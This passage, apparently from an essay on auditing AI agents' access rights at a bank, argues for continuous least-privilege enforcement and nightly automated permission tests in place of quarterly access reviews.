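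The objection about timing is harder to answer. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that quarterly reviews may suit human staff, but that large numbers of short-lived agents need a system that enforces least privilege in real time. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in such systems, but the argument is sound, because if an agent's permissions change every ten minutes, a list from 30 September is accurate for only a few minutes.

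An auditor can instead examine the system that grants the permissions by testing its fixed limits, sampling its decisions from the whole period and checking that it ends access when tasks close. A fault that appears at a random time between quarterly tests goes undetected for about six weeks on average, and for up to three months. A daily automated test cuts the maximum to a day for the faults it covers. The bank could run the forbidden requests and the reach calculation every night before the payment job starts, and hold the payments if either fails. The auditor would then check that the tests ran every night, that they still catch a fault introduced on purpose, and that someone acted on each failure.
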